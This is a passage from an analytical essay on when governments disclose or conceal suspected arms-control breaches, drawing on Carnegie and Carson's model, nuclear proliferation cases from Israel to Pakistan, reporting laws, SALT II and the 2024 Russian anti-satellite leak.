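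The model also includes only one of the two dangers of publicity, threat, and leaves out pessimism. Carnegie and Carson assume that every complying state adds the same amount of value, and they note that the overall rate of cheating therefore cannot affect a state's willingness to comply. If self-defense is worth nothing instead of 4, the third state gets 5 from complying after a known breach and 3 from breaching, so it complies. For pessimism to matter, complying would have to be worth less when others cheat. If complying alone were worth only 2, the third state would prefer the 3 from a breach even if self-defense were worth nothing. The model thus supports the argument about threat, but the argument about pessimism depends on the sociology and on what officials wrote.

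### Thirteen nuclear programs

To see whether governments behave this way, Carnegie and Carson looked for states that pursued nuclear weapons in secret after the late 1960s and had not openly shown that they could build them. They left out Iran because the case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remained classified, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other governments did. This left thirteen cases, with Iraq counted twice.

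They treated any such program as a violation, even by a state that had never joined the NPT, because in practice the rule against new nuclear arsenals applied to everyone. Most of the hidden cases therefore involve violations of a widely shared expectation rather than a treaty obligation. Iraq was the only one of these states that belonged to the NPT while Washington was hiding its program.

For each case, the researchers used declassified documents to establish whether American officials at the time expected pressure to reverse the program, and how they judged the risk of reactive violations. That risk had two parts, and it was high overall if either part was high. The first part was the regional threat, which was low if officials expected no other state to respond with nuclear weapons of its own, medium if one might, and high if several might. The second was the fragility of the nonproliferation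 rule itself, which was greatest from 1968 to 1978, lower until 1990, and lowest after that.

| | Officials expected a reversal | Officials did not expect a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of reactive violations | Publicized: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |
| Low risk of reactive violations | Publicized: Algeria, Libya | Publicized: Brazil, Argentina |

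All 13 cases match the prediction.

#### Israel, 1969

By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon. Officials saw almost no chance of getting Israel to give it up. Threats to reduce American support had failed, and so had offers of aid and security guarantees. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought it would be politically impossible for any Israeli prime minister to surrender the advantage.

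Officials also expected other states to react to Israel's nuclear capability. Joseph Sisco warned that Arab governments might feel threatened and ask Moscow for nuclear protection until they could build their own weapons. In a February 1969 paper, the State Department argued that if Israel's capability became known, technically capable states far beyond the Middle East would become more pessimistic about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They would then be more likely to choose nuclear weapons themselves and less likely to sign the NPT.

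In July, Kissinger told Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Since the United States could not control Israel's program, he argued, it might only be able to persuade Israel to keep the program secret. Prime Minister Golda Meir visited Washington that September and reached an understanding with Nixon. Israel would not test or declare a weapon, and the United States would probably stop pressing it to disarm or join the treaty.

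The secret was never complete. President Nasser of Egypt had spoken publicly of a possible Israeli bomb in 1960, and the New York Times reported in July 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. In 2014 slides, Carnegie and Carson called the policy a success partly because there were no major leaks until the 1980s. Their 2018 article acknowledges the newspaper story but still counts the program as hidden, because they found no sign that officials had authorized the leak. American officials had expected leaks. They hoped to maintain enough doubt to keep Israel's arsenal from becoming an established fact, and to delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

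It is hard to say whether official silence worked. Carnegie and Carson report in their appendix that Iraq began trying to acquire nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. If suspicion of Israel alone prompted this, official silence did not prevent a reaction. If Iraq had other reasons, we can learn little about the policy from its program. There was no wider rush to nuclear weapons after the 1970 story, which may be because official silence still mattered or because officials had exaggerated the danger.

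#### Brazil

In 1983, American intelligence expected Brazil to be able to produce highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, by the mid-1990s, and did not think the United States could do much about it. Brazil resented foreign limits on its access to technology, and West Germany and China were helping it, which made joint pressure unlikely. A Brazilian diplomat had already said in 1976 that the program would continue despite any pressure from abroad.

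So far the case resembles Israel's, but Brazil's region was much less dangerous. Argentina was the state most likely to respond, and it had been holding nuclear talks with Brazil on and off since 1967. Neither government believed that the other intended to build a bomb, and American analysts saw an intermittent rivalry without open hostility. Washington made no effort to hide Brazil's program.

Publicity did not make Brazil comply. According to Carnegie and Carson, American pressure angered both Brazil and Argentina so much that they put aside a dispute over hydroelectric resources and began to cooperate on nuclear matters. Brazil dismantled its program in 1990 and joined the NPT in 1998. Carnegie and Carson's game does not include this outcome, in which exposure gave two rivals a common grievance against the United States without reversing Brazil's program or provoking Argentina into building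 a bomb.

#### South Korea, 1975

When the United States discovered in 1975 that South Korea was moving toward a nuclear weapon, it feared the consequences at least as much as it had in Israel's case. Japan might respond, and the Soviet Union or China might promise North Korea nuclear support in a war. But South Korea depended on the United States for trade, loans, nuclear materials and defense. In March 1975 the American embassy in Seoul recommended confronting the government early and firmly.

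Washington made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on South Korea ratifying the NPT, and it threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid. In January 1976 South Korea suspended negotiations for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. That December it suspended the whole weapons program.

The United States did all this without openly accusing its ally. It quietly consulted the countries that might supply the technology, and officials spoke anonymously to newspapers. Carnegie and Carson count these steps as publicity and cite New York Times articles from August 1975 and August 1976. The 1976 article came out seven months after South Korea suspended the reprocessing talks, so it cannot have caused that decision. The 1975 article may have helped, but the private threats are the more obvious explanation.

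### How much the test supports

The study's main limit for a government choosing between a private complaint and a public accusation is its broad definition of publicity. Carnegie and Carson count sharing private information in almost any form, including confidential talks with other governments, reports to international organizations and authorized leaks. They therefore group South Korea and Taiwan with Iraq after 1990, where UN inspectors searched for weapons in front of the world's press.

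The other category is also broad, because a program counts as hidden if Washington concealed what it knew at any point, even if it was pressing the violator in private or had once spoken openly. In 1977, for example, the United States publicly took credit for stopping a South African nuclear test and only later began concealing what it knew. The study compares sharing information with withholding it, and does not test whether private pressure works better than public pressure.

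The game has the same gap, because the detecting state can only reveal or hide, which makes exposure the only way to get the suspected state to back down. A government that could get it to back down with a private warning might restore compliance without telling the third state about the breach. That would be worth about as much to the government as a successful exposure, which has a payoff of 10 in the game. Taiwan may have been such a case. It revived its nuclear weapons program in 1987 and gave it up again in 1988, after the United States presented it with intelligence about the program.

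The perfect score is also less impressive because a simpler rule, "disclose if you think it will work," gets 11 of the 13 cases right without considering reactive violations. Washington publicized all six programs it expected to reverse and hid five of the seven it did not expect to reverse. Only the cases of Brazil and Argentina show that the risk of a reaction made a separate difference.

Both of those depend on a debatable judgment. Carnegie and Carson rated the regional threat in each case as medium, meaning that one other state might respond, and then treated medium as low. In their game, however, a single reactive violation is enough to make hiding worthwhile. American intelligence judged in 1983 that Brazil would begin a serious weapons effort if it became convinced that Argentina had firmly decided to build nuclear explosives. Officials thought Brazil was unlikely to end up with a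 weapon, which is a fair reason to call the risk low. But if the risk were rated high, the theory would predict that Washington hid both programs, and it would do no better than the simpler rule.

The officials' own words are stronger evidence than the count. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying the public appearance of new nuclear powers, arguing that other states would react less to suspicion than to certainty. A classified 1985 review concluded that the rule against nuclear weapons might become psychologically harder to break the longer it went without an open violation. Officials wrote these papers for each other, so they had little reason to misstate their motives. The papers show that some officials reasoned as the theory describes, but not that they were right about how other states would react. The coding also records what officials expected, so it lists North Korea among the states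 likely to comply, even though North Korea later tested a nuclear device.

The most obvious rival explanation is that Washington was protecting its friends. American law required sanctions against states that pursued nuclear weapons, so acknowledging a friend's program could force Washington to punish it. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not allies, and that relations with South Africa and Pakistan changed greatly over the period. They concede that concealment in Pakistan's case was "overdetermined," because Washington had other strong reasons to keep quiet. South Korea and Taiwan also count against this explanation. Both relied on American protection, yet Washington still exposed them, though it used leaks rather than open criticism to spare them embarrassment.

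Iraq is a weaker counterexample than it seems. It was not an ally, but Carnegie and Carson mention in their appendix that the United States wanted more trade and closer relations with Baghdad in the 1980s, which made pressure harder to apply. A broader version of the rival explanation would be that Washington kept quiet about governments whose cooperation it wanted and which it could not easily coerce. That would explain Israel, Pakistan and Iraq about as well as the fear of reactive violations does. India is harder to explain this way, because Washington avoided public criticism of its 1974 nuclear test and hid its belief that the test had a military purpose, even though relations were poor.

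Carnegie and Carson consider two other explanations. A government might hide programs it cannot stop to avoid looking weak, but they reply that Washington publicized Brazil's and Argentina's programs without expecting to stop them. Or it might hide programs outside the NPT because inspectors were unlikely to find them. They reply that Washington hid the program of Iraq, a treaty member, and publicized those of Brazil, Argentina and Algeria, which had not yet joined. These replies are reasonable, but both depend on Brazil and Argentina, the same two cases that distinguish the theory from the simpler rule.

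### When the habit becomes known

A policy of hiding breaches may do damage even if hiding each one is the best choice at the time. Carnegie and Carson warn that once states know a powerful government conceals some violations, they may suspect breaches that never happened and arm themselves in response.

In the two situations above, replacing a detecting state that may hide breaches with an automatic monitor that has to report every one makes the third state comply less often under low suspicion and more often under high suspicion. Under low suspicion, the third state complies in all 100 cases if the detecting state hides the breaches it cannot reverse. With an automatic monitor it complies in only 80, because it responds to the 20 breaches that exposure fails to stop. Under high suspicion, the third state complies in 44 cases with an automatic monitor, and it can trust silence completely.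 If the detecting state keeps hiding breaches, the third state complies only in the 14 cases where it has seen the suspected state back down.

A detecting state cannot get the benefits of the automatic monitor just by promising to reveal everything. If the third state believed the promise, silence would reassure it again, and the detecting state would gain by hiding the next breach it could not reverse. The third state can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise. Carnegie and Carson therefore suggest that an international body may be a better monitor, since many governments take part in its work and it publishes more of its conclusions, although such a body often depends on intelligence from the same powerful states.

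Concealment also becomes harder to sustain over time. In their appendix, Carnegie and Carson outline a repeated game in which the third state picks up hints of its own. Suppose the third state initially sees a 25 percent chance of a hidden breach, and each year it hears a rumor that is twice as likely if there is a hidden breach as if there is none. Its estimate rises to 40 percent after one rumor and 57 percent after two, which is above the level at which it breaches the treaty itself, so hiding no longer works. The detecting state may have gained two years, but third states will trust its silence less the next time.

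Iraq is the clearest example of a hidden program coming to light. American intelligence saw warning signs from 1985, and by late 1989 senior officials had received a report of strong evidence that Iraq was trying to build a bomb. Washington did not raise this with Baghdad or in public. Its policy changed only in the summer of 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered on the border with Kuwait. After the war that followed, inspectors uncovered the whole program, and member states gave greater powers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that fears about hidden violations contributed to this reform, but the failure of the agency's own inspectors to find the program earlier would have been a reason for reform anyway.

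### Retaliating without explanation

In the Carnegie–Carson game, the detecting state punishes only after it has revealed the breach. A real government could also respond in secret, for example by exceeding its own treaty limit. Economists study such situations as repeated games with private monitoring, in which the same players interact repeatedly and each sees different, unreliable signs of what the others have done.

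Suppose a state detects what looks like a breach by its rival and secretly breaches the treaty in response. If the rival did not cheat, it discovers an unprovoked violation. If it did cheat, it still cannot tell whether the first state is punishing it or was cheating all along. In both cases the rival may respond in kind, and the first state will see the response as a new offense.

Even small error rates can start a cycle of retaliation. If each side wrongly detects a breach in 5 percent of years, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm between them within ten years. If each side also answers every breach it detects with one of its own, and detects 90 percent of the other's real breaches, a single false alarm leads to an average of ten retaliatory breaches. The exchange stops when one of these goes unnoticed.

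In 1998 the economist Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved that communication can restore cooperation in such games if the players care enough about the future and what they observe is informative enough. The players publicly report their observations, and later punishments depend on these reports, so everyone knows whom the others are punishing and when the punishment should end.

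This works only if no player can gain by reporting falsely. One way to ensure this is to let a player's reports affect the outcomes for others but not its own. Arms control rarely meets this condition, because a state that accuses another of cheating often gains more freedom to build weapons. This is one reason evidence matters even between two governments that are talking to each other.

A detecting state that intends to punish should therefore at least tell the suspected state which act it is responding to and what would end the penalty. Otherwise, the suspected state has no clear reason to return to compliance. The message can be private, but a third state that detects the retaliation will then see a breach by the government that was supposed to be enforcing the rules, and may draw the pessimistic conclusion the secrecy was meant to prevent. Openly suspending an obligation in response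 would avoid this confusion, but would require the detecting state to disclose the original breach.

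## Limits set at home: secret sources, reporting laws and leaks

Intelligence agencies are usually the first to object to an accusation, because it may expose their sources. Legislators often want the accusation made, and in the United States they have passed laws that require the government to report suspected violations. Either group, or a single official, can also leak the suspicion and make it public without the government's agreement.

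### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance*, the 2020 book that grew out of Carnegie and Carson's work on nuclear intelligence, describes the agencies' objection as one half of a trade-off. The incrimination benefit of disclosure is that other governments join in pressuring the violator and states tempted to copy it are deterred. The adaptation cost is the harm done when others change their behavior after learning how they were observed. A government faces a disclosure dilemma only when both are substantial. It can safely publish if nobody can exploit what it reveals, and it loses nothing by staying silent if it has nothing to gain from exposing the breach, perhaps because it dislikes the agreement anyway.

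Other states adapt to disclosures too. After seeing a satellite photograph of one hidden nuclear site, governments elsewhere may build theirs underground. Once a transcript of a telephone call is published, everyone on that network knows to stop using it, and publishing a detail that only five people knew may lead to an informant's imprisonment. Adapting can also mean destroying the evidence. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the wars in Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders sent people back to dig up the graves and scatter the remains.

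In a draft of their book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson list situations in which disclosure would do little harm to intelligence gathering. The target may be unable to adapt, for instance because it can't afford to move a factory underground. It may already know about the method. The information may be out of date, or a leak or a new technology may be about to expose the source anyway. An agency that wants to block a disclosure should therefore have to explain what the target would learn and how it could respond.

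An adversary that already knows about an intelligence method can still learn more about it from a disclosure, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. In October 1962 President Kennedy published photographs, taken by U-2 spy planes, of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They won him support at home and abroad, and showed that Moscow had broken its assurances. The Soviets already knew about the U-2, having shot one down in 1960. But in March 1963 the CIA's Office of National Estimates complained that the United States had revealed how its intelligence worked, from collection through analysis to policymaking, so that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." Later that month the CIA's director circulated a damage assessment that concluded the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

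The CIA was judging its own losses and had a strong incentive to stress them. Even if it was right, few people would say Kennedy should have kept the photographs secret, because the missiles could reach American cities and he needed allied support within days. Publicizing a slow treaty breach rarely brings as large a gain, so it may not justify the same loss of sources.

### Showing less

Governments try to escape the dilemma by disclosing only part of what they know. Partial disclosure is less persuasive than full disclosure would be, and how much less depends on why the audience doubted them.

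A state best protects its source by making an accusation without giving evidence. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had "conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield," but offered no evidence. In an article for Good Authority, Carnegie and Carson write that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the charge as a "crude provocation." Outsiders had little basis for deciding which government to believe. The United States had faced the same difficulty when it withheld details about Russia's 9M729 missile.

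The arithmetic used earlier for satellite photographs also applies to accusations. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a breach at 10 percent. It believes the accusing government would make the charge in 90 percent of real breaches, but also in 30 percent of innocent cases, because that government dislikes the suspected state. In 1,000 such cases, the 100 breaches produce 90 charges and the 900 innocent cases produce 270, so a charge raises the outsider's estimate to only 25 percent. If the government also had to publish evidence that it could produce in just 3 percent of innocent cases, false charges would fall from 270 to 27 and the estimate would rise to 77 percent. A government with a record of false or exaggerated claims has to publish stronger evidence to achieve the same effect, which puts more of its sources at risk.

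A sanitized summary, which intelligence officers call "scrubbed," gives the conclusion and some of the reasoning but leaves out how the agency knows. According to Carnegie and Carson, such a summary has a practical flaw and a political one. Peacekeepers who hear that one side broke a ceasefire need to know where and when before they can check. Listeners will also suspect that the accusing government cut evidence that didn't support its charge, since it almost always has a stake in the outcome.

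Publishing a single piece of raw evidence has a similar weakness. In 2019 the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a tanker, but even allies questioned what it showed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration published aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America without explaining where and how it took them, and Democrats accused it of declassifying selectively for political purposes.

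A government can show much more by briefing allies in confidence, but only to people already inclined to believe it. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Board of Governors votes on nuclear violations. Washington might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it would still need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia. Allied briefings work best when a few governments have the means to apply pressure, as the suppliers of nuclear equipment did in South Korea's case.

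A government can sometimes show the same fact with an open source, such as a commercial satellite image. Anyone can check it, so the accuser's reputation matters less, and the image itself reveals nothing about secret satellites or informants. But an image of a building seldom shows what goes on inside or who ordered it. For example, commercial images could neither confirm nor refute the American charge about a Chinese nuclear test in 2020. The choice of place can also point to a secret source, because if a government draws attention to an unremarkable valley, the suspected state will ask who told it to look there.

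### Giving the evidence to an international body

The remaining way to reveal less is to submit the evidence confidentially to an international organization, which Carnegie and Carson compare to a bank vault. The organization restricts the material to a few cleared staff, checks the claim against other information, including its own inspections, and announces only its conclusion. It must be able to keep secrets, and other states must regard it as unbiased, or its conclusion adds nothing to the accuser's claim.

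The United States supported the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia but at first refused to share intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The chief prosecutor complained that without it there could be no indictments. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material and held more witness hearings in closed session, American officials began to share what they knew, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

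The protection need not be perfect to be useful. One official told the researchers that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organization's systems, but most other states couldn't. A government weighing a confidential submission should therefore consider which states are likely to see it. If the suspected state is one of the few able to break in, submitting the information confidentially does little to protect the source.

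In their 2019 article, Carnegie and Carson tested whether governments share more intelligence with the IAEA when the agency is better able to protect it. They combined new data on these disclosures with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its ability to protect intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

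The first result follows fairly directly from the theory, but the second is harder to interpret. More sharing should bring more suspicious sites to light, so a fall in their number is surprising. It may mean that fewer governments dared to build such sites, or that governments hid them better. The agency also began to rely on outside intelligence after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Cold War had just ended and several countries were giving up nuclear ambitions for their own reasons. Any comparison of the years before and after has to separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of these other changes.

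An agency that depends on secret submissions is also vulnerable to the governments that supply them, which can choose what to hand over so as to direct scrutiny toward their rivals and away from their friends. After a graph in the agency's possession leaked to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned that poor vetting or careless handling of outside data would seriously compromise the agency's technical and political credibility. The leak had damaged that credibility, which makes a confidential submission more persuasive than a bare assertion.

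### A duty to report

Carnegie and Carson deliberately leave most domestic politics out of their theory. But Congress can demand to know about a finding that an American president wants to keep secret.

In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations at Congress's request. The following year Congress required annual reports on Soviet compliance, and it later extended the requirement to other countries. Under the present law, part of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the president must report by 15 April each year on how well other states are keeping their arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament agreements. The report must be unclassified, with classified annexes where needed, and its unclassified part must identify each open question about compliance as far as practicable. If a country is listed as noncompliant in two consecutive reports, the second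 must assess what the United States needs to do to compensate.

The reporting law sets a date by which officials from several departments must agree on a text, whereas without it an administration could keep putting off an awkward announcement. If a finding is left out, someone is responsible for the omission, and members of Congress who have seen the classified annex can tell whether the public version is weaker. Findings also become hard to drop, because if a country is named one year and left out the next, its critics will ask what it did to deserve that.

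In Carnegie and Carson's game, third states had no reason to believe a promise to reveal every breach. A reporting law makes such a promise more believable, because breaking it would mean misleading the legislature. Third states can then infer a little more from a report that lists no breaches. For the same reason, a government that thinks disclosure would set off reactive violations will find the law a nuisance.

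The duty still leaves officials much room to stay quiet. They can move a finding to the annex, describe a suspected violation as a "concern," or miss the deadline. After the August 2005 edition, no public report appeared until July 2010. The law concerns compliance with agreements, so it does not require a finding against a country that never joined the treaty in question. Congress has used other laws for such cases, including the Pressler and Solarz amendments, which made aid to Pakistan depend on its nuclear conduct.

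### What the SALT II debate did with the findings

Once a finding reaches legislators, they will use it to argue about the treaty as a whole. The debate over SALT II, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that President Carter signed in June 1979, began with an argument about Soviet compliance with the SALT I agreements. The State Department had told the Senate in 1978 that whenever the United States had complained in private under those agreements, the Soviet Union had either stopped the activity or explained it satisfactorily. Supporters of SALT II took this as proof that the Soviet Union could be held to its word. Opponents took the same record as evidence that it exploited every vague phrase, for instance by deploying a larger missile than American negotiators had thought the text allowed.

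The argument also drew secret sources into public debate. In the Iranian revolution, the United States had just lost the listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests, and Senator John Glenn, a Democrat, withheld his support because he doubted that other systems could replace them. To reassure senators like Glenn, the administration had to discuss how it would detect cheating, which intelligence agencies prefer to keep secret. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never approved it.

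Both governments said they would observe the limits anyway, so the dispute continued. In 1983 the Republican senator James McClure collected evidence that Moscow was violating SALT II, and the Democratic senator Joseph Biden evidence that it was not. Malcolm Wallop's article in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder compares their arguments.

| Limit in the treaty | McClure's charge | Biden's answer |
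|---|---|---|
| One new type of intercontinental missile | The Soviet Union was testing two | Differences in size counted as a violation only after the twelfth test, and there had been three |
| 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | The Soviet total was higher | The CIA's count kept it within the limit |
| No testing of rapid reloading of missile silos | Soviet forces had practiced reloading | The Pentagon itself said that reloading took at least a few days |

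More intelligence would have settled very little of this. Both senators accepted that Soviet crews had reloaded silos repeatedly in the summer of 1980, but the treaty did not define "rapid" reloading. The total number of launchers and bombers depended on whether to count the Fencer aircraft. The weight carried by the second new missile differed by over 200 percent from that of any similar Soviet missile, far beyond the 5 percent allowed, yet the twelve-test rule gave Biden a sound legal answer. When a dispute is about the treaty's text, exposing a source helps the accused state learn how to avoid detection and does almost nothing to prove a violation.

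Wallop was closer to McClure, but he criticized both. He thought Biden was reduced to defending Soviet conduct on technicalities, while McClure implied that strict compliance would have made the United States safe. He also pointed out that Biden acknowledged Moscow had failed to dismantle 95 older weapons and so exceeded the overall limit of 2,400, but did not call this a violation. Biden accepted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and still supported SALT II, which Wallop thought contradictory. These positions can be consistent, because a state may cheat on a treaty that has no inspections but comply with one that satellites can check.

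Classified judgments reached the public during this argument whether or not the administration released them. In April 1982 the Washington Post reported the CIA's view that SS-16 mobile missiles at Plesetsk were ready to fire but did not meet the agency's definition of "deployed." An administration that shares such a nuanced finding with Congress can expect disputes over its distinctions.

### The anti-satellite leak of 2024

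In early 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to confront Russia privately about an anti-satellite weapon that was reportedly nuclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia had not deployed the weapon, so the administration aimed to prevent a breach.

The administration's spokesman, John Kirby, later explained its usual procedure in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024). Officials first check whether they can release any of the intelligence without exposing sources and methods. They then speak to allies, Congress and perhaps the country concerned before agreeing on wording for the public. American agencies had known of Russia's general interest in such a weapon for many months, if not years, but had become more confident about the details only in recent weeks. They advised that private talks could be much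 more effective than immediate publicity.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had arranged to brief four leading members of the House of Representatives on Thursday, 15 February. They included Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. On Wednesday, Turner made the intelligence available to the other members of the House and issued a public statement about a "serious national security threat," calling on President Biden to declassify the information. At a press briefing that afternoon, Sullivan said he was "a bit surprised," given that the meeting was already scheduled for the next day (Factba.se, *Press Conference*, 2024). He would not confirm that the meeting and Turner's statement concerned the same matter.

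Turner's statement did not mention Russia or satellites. Reporters supplied those details within hours, and according to SpaceNews, their stories pressured the White House to confirm them. On Thursday, Kirby acknowledged that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but declined to say whether it was nuclear. *Russia has obtained ‘troubling’ capability for anti-satellite space weapon, White House says* (Madhani and Miller, 2024) reports that Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, had warned Turner beforehand about going public. It also quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who called the story a ruse to get Congress to approve aid for Ukraine.

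It is unclear whether Moscow received a private warning before Turner spoke, because Kirby said at one point that the United States was already engaging with Russia and at another that it planned to. It is also unclear whether the administration approved Turner's wording in advance. A reporter told Kirby that the intelligence agencies had said it did. Kirby denied that anyone had agreed to publicity and would not discuss the clearance. Both accounts could be true if officials had approved a notice to House members and Turner then went further.

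Private diplomacy still went ahead. The following week, CBS News' *U.S. warns Russia against nuclear-capable anti-satellite weapon* reported that Washington had warned Moscow directly and that CIA director William Burns had contacted Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service. At the Munich Security Conference, Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the matter with the foreign ministers of India and China because Washington wanted their governments to press Moscow. Russia denied intending to put nuclear weapons in space.

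The administration mainly lost control of the timing. Kirby said that it would eventually have told the public, so Turner probably shortened the period of confidentiality by weeks or months. In that time, Russia could have dropped or delayed the project without appearing to give in, whereas after 15 February any retreat would have looked like an admission. The disclosure may also have damaged the source. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), thought that it might have hurt intelligence collection, though outsiders cannot check this.

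Publicity also had advantages. Washington could now raise the issue openly, and in April it joined Japan in proposing a UN Security Council resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The vote isolated Moscow but did not bind it to anything. In June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Turner accused the administration of "sleepwalking" toward the day of the weapon's launch and argued that revealing more details would help deter Moscow. His argument is strongest if Russia cares about the opinion of India and China, whose satellites would be at risk. But Blinken could have shown them the evidence without a public statement.

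### How long will it stay secret?

Before choosing silence, a government should estimate how long the finding can stay secret and what silence will cost if it comes out. Let h be the chance that the story emerges in the coming year, b the value of keeping it secret for that year, and X the extra damage if it comes from a leak instead of an announcement now. If an early leak destroys the whole value of secrecy, waiting is worthwhile on average when

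(1 − h) × b > h × X

If the risk of a leak within a year is 10 percent, waiting is better unless a leak would do more than nine times as much harm as a year of secrecy does good. The threshold falls to four times at a 20 percent risk, and to equal harm and good at 50 percent. A government that wants a few weeks for private talks can accept a much higher annual risk than one that hopes to stay silent for a decade. Even if half of all such secrets come out within a year, a steady risk would mean only about a 5 percent chance of exposure in any given four weeks.

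The risk of a leak rose suddenly in 2024 because far more people gained access. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others, telling only the eight congressional leaders who normally receive the most sensitive briefings creates about an 8 percent chance of a leak. Telling all 435 members of the House raises that to about 99 percent. The deadline for the annual compliance report raises the risk in a similar way, as does a building site that commercial satellites can photograph.

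The damage from a leak, X, is harder to estimate. It includes the anger of allies who learn they were left out, the suspicion of legislators, and any penalty the law requires once the facts are public. Silence can also do harm even if nothing leaks. Before the 1960 presidential election, President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs suggesting that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. He kept them secret, and the public continued to fear a "missile gap" that did not exist.

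A government has more influence over X than over h. It can brief the legislators most likely to object before they learn of the matter elsewhere, and record why it chose to wait. It can also clear a public statement before sending the first private warning, so that it has one ready if a leak forces it to speak early.

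## Keeping quiet: Pakistan's nuclear program

Pakistan has never joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty by developing a nuclear weapon in the 1980s. But it broke a series of promises to the United States and defied the general expectation that no more states would build such weapons. American law also set penalties for certain nuclear activities, regardless of which treaties a country had signed. The US government learned of many such activities in Pakistan and kept most of them from the public. It complained to Pakistan in private and set limits, but imposed no penalty when Pakistan crossed them.

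Most of the evidence comes from declassified papers that the historian William Burr collected for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Many documents are still secret, and much of what is available on the later years comes from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which wanted a harder line than the State Department. The papers are therefore a better guide to what officials knew and argued than to why the president made his decisions.

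### From a penalty to a waiver

According to the National Security Archive (2010), American analysts assumed from 1974 to 1978 that Pakistan would use plutonium for a bomb, and American diplomats concentrated on stopping a French sale of a reprocessing plant. A bomb can also use enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction has been raised. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5 percent of that isotope, and a bomb needs around 90 percent. In 1978, British customs officials first noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases that led to the discovery of a secret enrichment project in Pakistan. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands and built a network to buy the parts.

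In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, a 1976 law that barred aid to states outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. Pakistan continued its nuclear program. That autumn the American envoy Gerard Smith asked British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a tougher position but found "little enthusiasm."

Washington began to lower its aims before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* includes a June 1979 State Department cable that described the existing policy as having "reached a dead end." The cable proposed lifting the sanctions and persuading Pakistan not to test a device. By September, officials were discussing a "no-test/no-transfer" understanding, under which Pakistan would also agree not to pass sensitive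 technology to other states.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made Pakistan the main route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being." Deng, whose government was already cooperating with Pakistan on nuclear matters, advised him not to mention the issue to Pakistan at all.

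In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the Symington amendment for five years. Congress also authorized an aid package that the Cato Institute puts at $3.2 billion, on the condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. State Department officials hoped that a closer relationship and modern conventional arms would make Pakistan feel secure enough to forgo a test. But the department's intelligence bureau wrote in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program."

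### Warnings without penalties

In the spring of 1982 American officials found that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear devices. The officials feared that Congress would find out and stop aid to Pakistan. In July Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, on a secret mission to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler.

Walters told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistanis had sent designs for weapon components to purchasing agents in several countries. He added that the law would require the administration to inform Congress. Zia denied everything. The next day he accepted in conversation that the information must be right, but in his formal reply to Reagan he called it a "total fabrication." Walters took this as a way of saving face, and reported that Zia had understood the message.

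The purchasing continued, so Walters returned in October to warn that aid was in "grave jeopardy." This time he showed Zia drawings of Chinese-influenced bomb designs that American intelligence had obtained, at some risk to the source. Zia gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device.

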